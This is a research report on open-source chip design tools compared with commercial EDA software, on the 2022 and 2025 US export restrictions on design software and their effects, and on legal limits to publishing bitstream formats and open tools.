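Basilisk's circuit description uses SystemVerilog, an extended form of Verilog that Yosys only partly supported, so the group first needed a chain of other programs to convert it. Later work used a new front end, Yosys-Slang, which reads the code directly. Together with the other improvements, it reduced synthesis time to 1.7 hours.

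In OpenROAD, the group adjusted the placement and routing settings and blocked off small areas near the power grid, where wires tended to crowd. These changes reduced the chip's area from 39 to 34 square millimetres. The final routing had no design-rule violations.

The manufactured chips run at up to 62 MHz at their normal 1.2 volts, and up to 102 MHz at 1.64 volts. The 62 MHz speed is about a fifth below the 77 MHz estimate that Yosys and ABC produced before layout.

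Most of Basilisk's slowness comes from its old process. The number of gates in a chip's longest path allows a rough comparison across processes. Basilisk's longest path has 51 gates, while a related chip that the group made with commercial tools has 46. With 46 gates and the same delay per gate, Basilisk would run at about 69 MHz instead of 62. By this measure, expert users with access to the tools' developers got within about 11 percent of commercial tools on speed. The comparison doesn't cover area or power, where other tests show larger gaps.

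### Measured comparisons with commercial tools

Two recent studies each ran the same circuits through open and commercial flows. *Using Open Source EDA Tools in ASICs for HEP* used IHP's open kit and two blocks from a readout chip for particle detectors: a state machine that packages data and a filter that removes noise common to many channels. *Toward Sustainable and Transparent Benchmarking for Academic Physical Design Research* used an encryption circuit (AES), a small processor (Ibex) and an image compressor (JPEG) with two academic kits, NanGate45 (45 nm) and ASAP7 (7 nm).

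The table gives the open flow's result divided by the commercial one, so 2.0 means twice as much.

| Circuit | Kit | Cell area | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| State machine | IHP 130 nm | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Noise filter | IHP 130 nm | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| AES | NanGate45 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Ibex | NanGate45 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| JPEG | NanGate45 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| AES | ASAP7 | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| Ibex | ASAP7 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| JPEG | ASAP7 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

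All the power figures are software estimates. In the academic kits, the open flow also missed the target clock period for five of the six layouts, by 4 to 16 percent, while the commercial flow missed it for three, by less than 2 percent. OpenROAD's Andrew Kahng co-wrote the study, which presents the commercial results as a reference point and warns against using them to rank tools.

Synthesis seems to cause most of the difference in power between the commercial and open flows. In the study's test of mixed flows on a two-layer AES chip, the design from the fully commercial flow used 20.3 milliwatts. Replacing only the synthesis program with Yosys raised this to 38.8, and the design from the fully open flow used 46.3. Synthesis therefore accounts for about 70 percent of the gap on that circuit.

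*ForgeEDA* (2025) also found a large gap at this stage when it compared Yosys with Synopsys's Design Compiler on 20 circuits. Yosys could not read four of them, and on the other 16 its results had 20 percent more delay and 77 percent more area on average.

Basilisk suggests that much of this gap is avoidable, since its synthesis changes cut logic area from 1.8 to 1.1 million gate equivalents. Some of that gain came from tuning for one design and one process, so ordinary users won't get all of it automatically. Using twice the power hardly matters for a student project, but it would be a serious disadvantage in an AI data centre, where electricity and cooling limit how many chips the operator can run.

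### The most advanced process with a working chip

One page of OpenROAD's documentation reports more than 600 tapeouts in SKY130 and GF180, while the introductory page describes the completed designs as "silicon-ready tapeouts for technologies up to 12nm". A silicon-ready layout may never have been sent to a factory, so the smallest process in such a list can be much smaller than the smallest one used to make a working chip.

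| Process | Design | What its makers report |
|---|---|---|
| 130 nm, IHP | Basilisk | Measured at 62 MHz |
| 110 nm, Chinese factory | RISC-V microcontroller | Powered on and ran a program |
| 55 nm, ICsprout | RetroSoC, a RISC-V chip | Fabricated, 100 MHz |
| 28 nm | RISC-V processor for Linux | Taped out |
| 12 nm, GlobalFoundries | BlackParrot | Layout without rule violations |
| 7 nm, ASAP7 | Various | Layouts only, no factory exists |

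The smallest process on which open tools had reportedly produced a finished chip by the end of 2026 is 55 nm. *ECOS Studio* (Wang, 2026) reports the "successful fabrication" of RetroSoC at 100 MHz, with open tools and ICsprout's open kit. Wang's summary gives no measurements, so there is less evidence for this chip than for Basilisk. The ECOS Team laid out RetroSoC with its own place-and-route software, which grew out of the iEDA project, rather than with OpenROAD.

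ECOS Team's *Open Source EDA + Open Source IP + Domestic Process* (2025) gives more detail about the team's 110 nm chip, a microcontroller with 128 kilobytes of memory and a clock of 24 to 192 MHz. It was the team's fourth successful tapeout at 110 nm. The team estimates that a chip of about a million gates now costs 50,000 to 100,000 yuan to design and make with open tools, if the designer doesn't need the best performance.

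At 28 nm, the evidence goes no further than tapeout. *iEDA* (2023) reports that the team sent the design of a Linux-capable processor to a factory and expected the chip back by May 2023. The team used commercial tools for sign-off, so the flow was only partly open. A summary of a later talk, from COSCUP (2025), also lists chips taped out at 28 nm but doesn't mention whether they worked.

The 12 nm result is further from a finished chip. Kahng and Spyrou call it a "tape-in", meaning a completed layout that its designers have not sent for manufacture. It shows that OpenROAD could satisfy a real factory's rules at 12 nm in 2020, but with no manufactured chip, nobody could measure the design's speed.

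Layouts made with the ASAP7 design kit can never become chips, so the 1.48 GHz speed of the processor that an AI agent laid out with it is a simulation result. Such layouts are still useful for comparing designs. According to OpenROAD (2025), the start-up Ascenium uses OpenROAD with ASAP7 on circuits of up to one square millimetre to choose between processor designs. If a design fails badly in OpenROAD, Ascenium's engineers conclude that the circuit description needs work, which they can do without knowing the exact speed of a finished chip.

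### What is missing at 7 nm and below

The first obstacle is that advanced factories keep their process design kits confidential. *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* notes that designers can't solve this themselves, because only the factories can decide to open their kits. A customer could adapt OpenROAD to a confidential kit but could not share the work. Each customer would have to repeat it, and OpenROAD's developers would not see the errors that customers found.

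Smaller processes also have more numerous and stricter design rules. On many layers, the wires are too close together for the factory to print in one exposure, so it splits them between two or more masks, and the router has to draw them so that they can be split. OpenROAD has trouble even with ASAP7's published rules. In the comparison with the commercial flow, it left 161, 564 and 1,249 violations in the three ASAP7 layouts, where the commercial flow left 0, 0 and 3. Neither flow left any in NanGate45. The study stopped routing after 20 rounds, and more rounds might have removed some violations, but a factory would normally expect none.

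Sign-off requires accurate predictions as well as legal shapes. Delays in a 7 nm chip depend heavily on thin, resistive wires and on small variations between transistors. A factory, or a software company that works closely with it, can compare a program's predictions with measurements of the factory's test chips. OpenROAD's developers have no ASAP7 chip to measure. They could tune their timing analysis to match a commercial program on a confidential process, as they did at 12 nm, but the factory would still have to accept the result for sign-off.

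TSMC has previewed an "AI Design Kit" that combines AI agents with its own manufacturing knowledge (Shilov, 2026, *TSMC gives a sneap peak at AI Design Kit*). If TSMC offers the kit only to customers who sign confidentiality agreements, developers of open tools will lack another resource that commercial users have.

**Memory generators.** A processor or AI accelerator needs a lot of memory on the chip. The usual kind, SRAM, stores each bit in a cell of six transistors, and factories often pack these cells more tightly than their ordinary rules allow. A memory generator arranges the cells into a block of the size a designer needs. Ascenium's engineers lack one, so they fill their ASAP7 layouts with mock memories, which take up space but can't store anything. ICsprout's kit also had no memory generator when it was released.

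*ORRAM* (2026) offers a partial solution within OpenROAD by building memories from ordinary standard cells. The method works with any kit that has suitable cells, but the memories take up more area per bit than SRAM. ORRAM does not yet optimise its memories for speed or power, or divide large memories into banks. Designers have to request each memory themselves, because Yosys can't yet pass memory requirements to the generator.

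**High-speed interfaces.** An AI chip has to exchange data with external memory and other chips at very high rates. The circuits that do this, called PHYs, are partly analogue, so their performance depends on the exact shape and symmetry of each device. Open chips usually avoid them and use slower, fully digital connections. Basilisk, for example, reads its external memory at up to 124 megabytes per second. An Nvidia B200 has a memory bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second, about 65,000 times as much.

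Open tools can produce analogue circuits, but much of the work is manual. In the particle-physics study, the designers also laid out an oscillator, which generates a clock signal, and it reached 2.65 GHz in simulation. The commercial software arranged matching devices automatically, but in the open tools the designers had to group and adjust them by hand. The ECOS Team plans an open interface for DDR3 memory at 55 nm and expects it to bring open chips to about the level of a mainstream computer from 2005.

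Coding agents could help with the router and the memory generator, but they can't obtain rules or measurements that a factory won't share.

### The factory's own checks

A GDSII file contains shapes on numbered layers. It needs no licence key or signature from a design program, and a factory can make masks from it regardless of which software drew the shapes. The factory runs its own rule checks before making the masks, because masks are expensive and a fault in one design can affect other customers' chips on the same wafer.

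On shared runs, the organiser often checks the layouts before manufacture. wafer.space's team wrote a "precheck" program for its first run. For its third, the company requires a "clean GDS", a layout that passes the checks, by 16 December 2026. Designers can usually run the same checks themselves and fix any errors before submitting.

These checks test whether the factory can make the shapes, not what the circuit is for, so a layout for a forbidden AI accelerator could pass as easily as one for a chess chip. But factories know who is paying and already screen customers, and they can ask what a chip does and refuse the order.

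Open tools can therefore replace the companies that sell design software, but not the factory. A factory that keeps its process confidential can refuse a customer who asks for the process design kit, and can refuse again when the customer submits a layout. If it publishes the kit, it can refuse only the layout. No factory has published a kit for 7 nm or below, so a designer using only open tools for those processes would still need the factory to supply the kit and accept the layout.

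## What happened when governments restricted chip design software?

In August 2022, the US government restricted exports of software for designing the most advanced chips. In May 2025, it went much further and stopped the three largest vendors from supplying their design tools to China, then reversed the decision after about six weeks.

### The 2022 rule on gate-all-around transistors

A transistor is a tiny switch, in which a gate turns the current through a channel on or off. The smaller the transistor, the harder it is for the gate to shut the current off completely. In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate surrounds the whole channel, which gives it better control. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022) describes this structure as key to processes of 3 nm and below. The Bureau (BIS)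 is the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports. From 14 October 2022, its rule required a licence to export a design program to China and many other countries if the program met both of these conditions:

- It is "specially designed" for developing chips with gate-all-around transistors.
- It is specially designed to turn a circuit description into a layout file, or to optimise power or timing.

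Most design software does not depend on the type of transistor, because the factory's PDK contains the transistor details. The same router can lay out an old chip or an advanced one. BIS acknowledged that it can be difficult to tell whether a program is specially designed for gate-all-around chips, so it delayed the rule by 60 days and asked companies which features particularly suit such chips. The rule applied whether or not the exporter supplied a PDK with the program, so a vendor could not avoid it by sending the two separately.

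The rule's wording is narrow. It would probably not cover OpenROAD, even without the general exemption for published software, because OpenROAD was not specially designed for gate-all-around transistors.

BIS did not explain why it drew the rule so narrowly, but the rule's origins suggest a reason. The rule put into US law a December 2021 agreement to control this software, made by the governments in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on weapons and on goods with military uses. Cleary Gottlieb's *New Export Controls on Semiconductor and Gas Turbine Engine Technologies Expand CFIUS* (2022) interprets the rule as a sign that BIS still preferred to act with other countries. For a wider rule, the US would have needed the other governments' agreement or had to act alone. BIS also used a law that covers technologies "essential to the national security", and ordinary design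 software, which engineers use for chips of every kind, fits that description less easily.

The rule's effect is hard to measure because design software was not the only obstacle. Very few factories make gate-all-around chips, and a Chinese designer with the right software would still have needed one of them to manufacture its design.

### Forty days in 2025

BIS sent letters to Cadence and Siemens on 23 May 2025. Synopsys (2025) received its letter on 29 May and withdrew its financial forecasts the same day. According to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025), the letters required a licence to export, re-export or transfer design software if any party to the deal was in China or was a Chinese military user anywhere. BIS published no rule. TrendForce's *China Revenue at Risk as U.S. Curbs Slam EDA Giants* (2025) describes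 a week of rumours before all three companies confirmed receiving notices.

The letters covered two broad categories of software and technology, 3D991 and 3E991, which are not limited to gate-all-around chips. Cadence had sold tools in the same categories in China since at least 2015, years before any factory made gate-all-around chips in volume. A Chinese company designing a simple controller on a 20-year-old process now faced the same restriction as one designing an AI accelerator. None of the three vendors makes FPGAs, so the episode does not show what would happen if an FPGA maker withdrew its software.

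Although the vendors could in principle apply for licences, they stopped supplying China. Free Malaysia Today's *Synopsys halts China sales due to US export restrictions* (2025) says Reuters saw an internal letter in which Synopsys told its staff in China to halt sales and services and take no new orders. Digitimes reported that Synopsys also closed its support portal to everyone in the country, including local employees of multinational companies. Caixin's *Major Chip Design Software Firms Block China Downloads* (2025) adds that several vendors suspended updates and downloads for mainland customers. By 29 May, a source at a Chinese design company could no longer download Calibre, the Siemens program that many chip designers use to check finished layouts.

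The vendors restored access in stages:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 5 June | Presidents Trump and Xi speak by telephone |
| Within days | Engineers in China report that the Synopsys and Cadence support portals work again |
| By 12 June | Synopsys resumes some sales of hardware and ready-made circuit designs, but not of its main design tools |
| 2 July | BIS withdraws the letters |
| 3 July | Siemens announces that it has restored full access |

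The reports that portals were working come from Tom's Hardware's *Vital chipmaking software access restored to China*. In mid-June, Synopsys still could not take on new Chinese customers, according to TrendForce's *Synopsys Reportedly Resumes Limited Sales in China, but Key EDA Tools Remain* (2025). The letters applied to Cadence and Siemens for 40 days and to Synopsys for 34.

The timing suggests that the restrictions were a bargaining tool in a trade dispute. They were part of a wider set of measures that, as Tech Monitor reported, also affected chemicals for chip factories. Cadence's annual report, *CDNS FY 2025 Form 10-K*, warns that the US might reimpose the restrictions because negotiations with China were continuing. It also notes that China and other countries had responded to US trade measures, and that China's response included export controls on rare earths. Fishman's comparison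 of clothing and rare earths applies here, because each country was withholding something the other could not quickly replace. The restrictions ended too soon to show what a permanent ban would do.

### What the cut-off cost the vendors

Cadence reports that its Chinese revenue fell during the restrictions, mainly because it delivered less software, but that revenue still rose by 19 percent over the whole year. The first row of this table comes from Cadence's accounts, and the other two are calculated from its totals.

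| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue in China (millions) | $680 | $573 | $680 |
| Revenue elsewhere (millions) | $3,410 | $4,068 | $4,617 |
| China's share of the total | 16.6% | 12.3% | 12.8% |

The cut-off is hard to see in these figures. In Cadence's *Exceeded Q2 Guidance for Revenue & Non-GAAP EPS* (2025), the company's finance chief said that growth elsewhere had more than made up for the loss, and raised the forecast for the year. But lost orders are slow to show up in annual revenue, because Cadence records about three quarters of its revenue gradually over the life of each contract. An order lost in June mostly reduces revenue in later quarters.

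Between 2023 and 2025, Cadence's revenue grew by 35 percent outside China but not at all in China. Some Chinese customers may have moved to domestic suppliers, but revenue there fell in 2024, before the letters. Cadence also warns that revenue in a region can vary with the timing of hardware deliveries.

On its September 2025 results call, Synopsys (2025) reported that total revenue had risen 14 percent to $1.74 billion, but sales of its ready-made circuit designs had fallen 8 percent. Its chief executive, Sassine Ghazi, attributed the fall partly to the restrictions, which he said had "disrupted design starts in China". He also cited difficulties at a major factory customer and some of the company's own product decisions that had not worked out. Sales of these designs were growing again by the quarter that Synopsys (2026) reported in August 2026.

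Ghazi's mention of design starts also indicates that the cut-off most hurt customers who were starting new chips, because that is when companies buy ready-made circuits, such as a memory interface. A company halfway through a design already had its tools and circuits and could carry on.

### Copies that were already installed

The letters restricted exports and transfers but could not disable software already running on customers' computers. Existing customers lost updates and technical support but could keep using their tools until their licences expired. If end dates are spread evenly, between 5 and 6 percent of two-year licences and 11 percent of one-year licences expire in any 40-day period. During a year-long ban, every one-year licence and half of the two-year licences would have expired.

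Old copies of design software also stay useful for longer on old processes. While a factory is still refining a process, it may change the design rules and PDK, and designers may then need a newer version of the software. A factory that has run the same 130 nm process for two decades has little reason to change them, so an old program can stay usable there for as long as ISE has in teaching laboratories.

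Some users of chip design software never had a licence. Cadence says in its annual report that it may struggle to collect debts from customers on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations that need special permission to receive American technology. Those debts include money from anti-piracy enforcement and legal settlements, so at least some listed organisations had used Cadence's products without paying for them. The debts don't show how common unlicensed copies are. Such copies get no official updates or support, but a factory can't distinguish their output from that of licensed ones.

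The restrictions on Huawei have lasted longer than those of 2025. The US added Huawei to the Entity List in May 2019, which required vendors to get a licence before supplying it with American design tools. In 2023, Huawei released a phone with a processor of its own design, made in China on a 7 nm process. The restrictions had not prevented a well-funded company from designing a 7 nm chip, though it may have used old copies of the American tools, unlicensed copies, new Chinese tools or some mixture.

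### How a military university kept buying from Cadence

In July 2025, the same month the US lifted the restrictions, Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to break export controls. The customer was the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which is led by China's Central Military Commission. The US had put the university on the Entity List on 18 February 2015 because it used American parts in supercomputers believed to support simulations of nuclear explosions.

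According to the Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*, Cadence's export control officer told staff about the listing on the day it happened, but the company's Chinese subsidiary kept selling to the university under the alias Central South CAD Center (CSCC). Cadence employees installed hardware on the university's campus, and university staff downloaded software from Cadence's portals. In May 2015, the head of sales in China told colleagues to write "CSCC" in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". The sales staff earned commissions, and some hid the customer's identity from compliance employees.

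Cadence stopped selling to CSCC in September 2020. A month later, Cadence allowed CSCC to transfer its contracts to Phytium, a chip company with close ties to the university, and it kept supplying Phytium until February 2021. The US put Phytium on the Entity List that April. According to the Department of Justice's criminal charge, the US did not add the name CSCC until June 2022, more than seven years after it had listed the university.

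The Department of Justice counts at least 59 illegal exports, and the Bureau of Industry and Security charged 56 violations. According to Cadence's annual report, the sales were worth $45.3 million, and the company paid $140.6 million in penalties and forfeitures, about three times as much. Cadence is also on probation for three years and must audit its export compliance.

CSCC was an alias that Cadence could easily have seen through. Some of the contracts stated that the work would take place at the university, and the software was downloaded from Cadence's own servers, so the company knew enough to refuse the customer and was able to do so. It kept supplying the software for more than five years because the employees who knew the customer had a financial reason to keep selling. The 2025 letters were easier to enforce because they applied to a whole country, so vendors only had to know where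 a customer was and didn't have to find out who it really was.

To make hidden customers easier to catch, BIS later extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by organisations on the Entity List. The rule took effect on 29 September 2025, but in November BIS suspended it for a year, with a possible extension. The rule would cover a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name, but a vendor would still have to find out who owned it. It might not cover a partner such as Phytium, whose ties to a listed organisation are looser.

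### Chinese commercial and open tools

China has its own design software companies, including Empyrean, Primarius and Semitronix. In mid-2025, their products still fell short of American ones, especially for gate-all-around chips, according to DQIndia's *China revenue at risk as US curbs slam EDA giants*. The US had already tried to hold back these substitutes by adding Empyrean to the Entity List in December 2024.

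Although brief, the cut-off strengthened the case for these companies, because Chinese design firms now know that a letter from the US government can stop their updates within a week. In late 2025, the Chinese government was encouraging businesses to rely less on American technology (Design & Reuse, 2025). Cadence tells investors in its annual report that restrictions may push customers towards "a growing class of foreign competitors and open source alternatives", or lead them to develop their own tools.

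China's main open project, iEDA, predates the 2025 letters, but it did not fully replace commercial software, since its developers had relied on commercial sign-off tools at 28 nm. ICsprout's open 55 nm kit came out three months after the US lifted the restrictions, and companies may not use it to mass-produce commercial products.

Revenue figures don't measure how many customers moved to open tools, because Cadence loses the same revenue whether a customer leaves for Empyrean or for the open-source iEDA. The shift in 2025 was probably small. Forty days is too short for a company to move a commercial design to unfamiliar software, and most customers had licences that outlasted the ban. There was also no complete open flow for the advanced chips that bring in much of the vendors' revenue. The open projects matter more as preparation for a longer cut-off, since no vendor can withdraw a copy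 that a Chinese company already has.

### Which chips did the restrictions reach?

The vendors could clearly refuse customers in 2025, which is one of the three conditions for a chokepoint. Within days of the letters, they had stopped new sales, downloads and updates across China. There is no sign that the vendors could see what customers were designing, and the letters didn't require them to, because the restrictions depended on a customer's location and identity. Whether users could bypass or replace the vendors' software depended on the manufacturing process.

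| Process | Alternatives to the three vendors | How long the restriction was effective |
|---|---|---|
| 55 nm and older | Open tools for modest digital chips, Chinese commercial tools, old copies | Hardly at all for a determined user |
| 28 to 7 nm | Old or unlicensed copies, and Chinese tools for some steps | 34 to 40 days, mainly for new projects |
| 3 nm and below | No complete Chinese set of tools in mid-2025 | From October 2022 to at least mid-2025 |

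The middle row matters most for AI hardware that China can manufacture itself. A company starting a 7 nm accelerator in June 2025 without licences would have had no good legal way to get a full set of tools, and open-source tools could not have produced a layout that a factory would accept. A company with two-year licences could have kept working throughout the episode, and Huawei's processor suggests that even a much longer ban would not have stopped the largest firms.

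Software control appears strongest at 3 nm and below, where there is no substitute, but its effect there is also hardest to separate from that of control over factories. A vendor's refusal to supply software would have a separate effect only if a designer had access to a gate-all-around process but lacked the software for it. This could happen to a Chinese customer of a foreign factory, or to a Chinese factory that developed such a process before Chinese software companies could support it.

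## Can law stop bitstream formats and open tools from being published?

The restrictions of 2022 and 2025 relied on a few companies that controlled who received their software. Nobody has that control over Yosys, OpenROAD or a published bit database, because anyone can copy them. To stop this work, a vendor would have to sue the people who decode its format, or a government would have to forbid them to publish.

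### Working out a format in the European Union

Copyright stops people from copying a vendor's program, but the black-box method doesn't require a copy. Article 5(3) of the European Union's *Directive 2009/24/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) protects this method. It lets anyone with the right to use a program observe, study and test how it works to find the ideas behind it, without the owner's permission, as long as they do so while loading or running the program as they are entitled to. Maló relied on this article to document the Spartan chips.

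Article 8 makes any contract term that conflicts with this right "null and void", so a vendor can't remove it in a licence agreement. The European Union did not otherwise change patent, trade secret or contract law.

World Programming wrote a competitor to SAS Institute's statistics software without seeing its source code, by studying copies that it had licensed for learning. In *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that copyright does not protect a program's functions or the format of its data files, and that SAS could not use the licence to stop a customer from studying the program. A bitstream is also a data file, so the ruling favours documentation projects, though no court seems to have applied it to an FPGA.

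Decompiling, or translating a program's machine code back into readable form, has narrower protection. Under Article 6, the European Union allows it only if it is indispensable for making an independently written program work with other programs. The information must not already be readily available, and the person may decompile only the parts they need. They may share what they learn only where interoperability requires it, which could be a problem for anyone who publishes a whole bit database.

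It is also unclear whether "other programs" includes a chip. The directive's preamble supports a broad reading, because the European Union wanted to let people connect all the components of a computer system, including those from different manufacturers. Even so, someone who has an AI agent decompile Vivado has a weaker legal position than someone who compares bitstreams.

Both articles protect only people with a right to use the program, and vendors decide who gets that right. Lattice Semiconductor's *Software License Agreement*, revised in October 2024, excludes employees of any company whose main business is FPGA synthesis or simulation, and YosysHQ may well be such a company. Xilinx's *DocNav End User License Agreement* (2026), which covers a program that displays manuals, provides for versions that are "not licensed for use in the European Union". The clause takes effect in December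 2027 and refers to an EU cybersecurity law, not to reverse engineering. But if AMD did the same with Vivado, Europeans might have no lawful copy to study.

### What the vendors' licences forbid

Xilinx's *End User License Agreement* (2017), which covers Vivado, has the broadest ban on reverse engineering of the three big vendors' licences. Users may not reverse-engineer the software "or the data files generated by the Software", which include bitstreams. AMD still uses this wording in the 2026 licence for its manual viewer. Altera's *Quartus Prime License Agreement Version 17.1* (2017) forbids users to "reverse engineer, or otherwise attempt to access the source code". Lattice's 2024 licence forbids attempts to "derive the source code of the Software" and does not mention bitstream formats.

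All three licences make exceptions for rights that the law guarantees. Altera's also requires users to notify the company in writing before they reverse-engineer anything, though Article 8 may void that condition in the EU.

Lattice once tried to protect the format itself. In June 2020, someone downloading its new Propel software noticed that the licence gave no right to use it "for reverse engineering a bit stream format". The BCS Open Source Specialist Group's *FPGA vendor Lattice acknowledges value of open source community* (2020) quotes the finder, who pointed out that Propel did not affect any chip that the open tools then supported, but worried that Lattice would add the clause to its other licences. Lattice withdrew the clause about eight hours after Hackaday published *Lattice Semiconductor Targets Bitstream Reverse Engineering in Latest Propel SDK License* (2020). In a statement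 reproduced in Hackaday's *Lattice Drops EULA Clause Forbidding FPGA Bitstream Reverse Engineering* (2020), the company thanked the open-source community and said it did not intend to hinder open FPGA tools.

Xilinx took a harder line in an older statement. In *Xilinx legal*, an undated newsgroup discussion, Austin, who evidently worked for Xilinx, passed on the company's position that it owns the bitstreams its software creates and that customers may use them only on Xilinx chips. Austin added that the licence applies whenever "our software is part of the chain", but asked "why would we care?" if someone used none of the company's tools, designs or patents.

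These are the clearest objections on record. No FPGA maker is known to have sued a documentation project, although a vendor may have sent warnings that never became public. One likely reason for the lack of lawsuits is that an open flow still needs the vendor's chip, so a vendor that sued would be attacking people who help sell its product.

### Copyright and contract in the United States

US copyright law is also fairly favorable to this work. Appeals courts held in 1992 (*Sega v. Accolade*) and 2000 (*Sony v. Connectix*) that copying a program to disassemble it can be fair use if that is the only way to reach the parts that copyright doesn't protect. Comparing bitstreams involves less copying than disassembling a program.

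Section 1201 of the copyright statute separately forbids breaking a technical lock, such as encryption, on a copyrighted work. Subsection (f) lets lawful users of a program break its lock solely to find out what an independently written program needs to work with it. They may share their findings, but only to make programs work together. Most documentation projects don't need this exception because an ordinary bitstream has no lock. The exception would matter to someone who decrypted the chip data inside a vendor's software, but it would not protect them from a claim that they had broken the software's licence.

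Contract is the bigger risk in the US, which has no equivalent of Article 8. In *Vault Corp. v. Quaid Software, Ltd* (1988), the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit refused to enforce a software company's ban on decompiling because the state law behind the ban conflicted with federal copyright law. Most later courts have upheld such terms. World Programming had won in Europe, but in 2017 a US appeals court upheld a judgment of about $79 million against it, partly because it had broken the licence's ban on reverse engineering.

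The closest case involving an FPGA maker is *Altera Corp. v. Clear Logic, Inc.* (2005), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit. Clear Logic asked Altera's customers for their bitstreams and used them to make fixed chips that did the same job, often more cheaply. Altera's licence allowed customers to use its software only to program Altera's own chips. The jury found that Clear Logic had induced customers to break that term and had copied the layout of Altera's chips. The court upheld an injunction and an award of about $36 million, including interest and costs. It treated the dispute as being about the use of bitstreams, which a contract may restrict, rather than the copying of software.

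Clear Logic lost even though its customers were the ones who broke their licences. A documentation project that asked volunteers to run Vivado and send in the results could in principle face the same claim. But Clear Logic was a rival that had cost Altera millions of dollars in sales, whereas a vendor would struggle to show any loss from an open flow for its own chips. It would also be hard to pursue people who only download the finished database, because they never agreed to the vendor's licence.

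### Why US export rules exclude published software

A government could not rely on current US export rules to stop publication. The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* (text in force in August 2026) excludes unclassified software or technical information from the rules once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website or presenting it at an open conference is enough. The exclusion also covers manuscripts and data that someone sends to a journal or co-author with the intention of publishing them.

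Export controls exclude published material partly because a licence can't keep a program from one country if everyone can download it. Without the exclusion, scientists might also need official permission to publish, which would conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech.

Yosys, OpenROAD and the bit databases all qualify for the exclusion, so a US developer needs no export licence to post them where anyone in China can download them. The exclusion would apply even to a version of OpenROAD written specially for gate-all-around transistors, if the developers published it. It does not apply to private work, such as the files that adapt OpenROAD to confidential factory processes.

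The eCFR text contains two exceptions. Published encryption software stays under the rules unless its source code meets further conditions. Files for making a firearm also stay under the rules if they are "ready for insertion" into a machine tool or 3D printer.

### Bernstein and Junger

The encryption exception led to the main US rulings on whether source code is speech. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method and its source code, and the government required a licence. In 1999, two of three judges on a federal appeals court found the licence requirement unconstitutional because officials could refuse a licence for almost any reason, had no firm deadline, and did not have to defend a refusal in court. The two judges stressed that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas to one another.

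That opinion has little formal force today. The court withdrew it to rehear the case with more judges, the government relaxed the encryption rules in January 2000, and the case ended without a final ruling on the question.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for a course on computers and the law. In 2000, another appeals court held in his case that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. This ruling still binds federal courts in four states. However, the judges also said the government may regulate what code does if the rule serves a substantial public interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. They sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption rules passed this test. In 2001, a third appeals court applied similar reasoning and upheld an order that stopped a magazine from posting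 a program to decrypt DVDs.

A written description of a bitstream format, like Project IceStorm's, probably has the strongest protection, because people read it to understand how a chip works. Source code for a router comes next, and a compiled program that nobody reads has the weakest protection. A rule requiring a licence to publish chip design software would face much the same objections as the rule Bernstein challenged. The government's best argument would be that publication creates a specific danger, but that would be hard to show for a general tool that students use to build chess chips.

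### What a government could still do

Neither ruling requires a government to pay for open tools. The US could let the NSF's grant to the OpenROAD Initiative expire in July 2027. That would slow the work, but Google and other companies also support OpenROAD. The European Commission and Chinese institutions pay for other open tools.

A government could also restrict who contributes. In October 2024, the maintainers of Linux removed about a dozen Russian developers from their official roles because of sanctions. Those developers lost their influence over the project but could still download and change the code. In 2023, some members of Congress wanted to require Americans to get a licence before working with Chinese organisations on RISC-V. A similar rule could cover OpenROAD.

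Pressure on hosting companies gets code removed quickly, but the removal doesn't last. After the US imposed sanctions on the cryptocurrency service Tornado Cash in 2022, GitHub removed the service's source code. Other people reposted it, and within weeks the Treasury confirmed that Americans could lawfully copy and publish the code.

Private services are easier to control than publication, because they have a known supplier and customer. Precision Innovations, for example, sells support for OpenROAD. Since October 2022, US rules have required Americans to get a licence before servicing certain equipment in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, even if the export rules don't otherwise cover the equipment. The government could extend this requirement to engineers who help a Chinese company adapt an open tool to a 7 nm process.

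The most drastic step would be to narrow the exclusion. Because it is a regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security could amend it without a vote in Congress, and it has never applied equally to all subjects. The Code of Federal Regulations' *15 CFR Pt. 734, Supp. 1* (2001) excluded encryption source code from its guidance on publishing, and the firearms exception followed in 2020. The firearms exception would be the more natural model for chips because it covers finished files for making a weapon but not the software used to draw them. An equivalent rule might cover a complete layout for an AI accelerator but not OpenROAD.

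### The case for and against limits

The argument for limits is that the US already restricts commercial software for the most advanced chips, so it makes little sense to let American developers build a free substitute, partly with public money. Publication also can't be undone, so restricting an open tool once it is good enough for those chips would be too late. Supporters could add that a rule limited to advanced processes would hardly affect students or hobbyists, who use older 130 nm processes.

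Restricting open tools would add little for now, because they can't yet produce an acceptable layout at 7 nm and the factories that make chips at that node already decide who gets a process design kit. It would also make the tools less useful as a check on vendor software, which is the purpose for which the European Commission funded openXC7. And the work could move abroad. The foundation behind RISC-V moved its legal home from the US to Switzerland in 2020 because members worried about American trade restrictions.

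On balance, the arguments support controls on private help with advanced chips more than controls on publishing, and the copies already in circulation strengthen that conclusion. Project Trellis released its ECP5 database under CC0, a licence that gives up the authors' rights as far as the law allows. A Google code server holds copies of that database and of the Project IceStorm documentation. Maló published the Spartan flow and its data under the Apache licence as a package that anyone can install. Even if a government persuaded these people to delete their own copies, everyone else could lawfully keep and share theirs.

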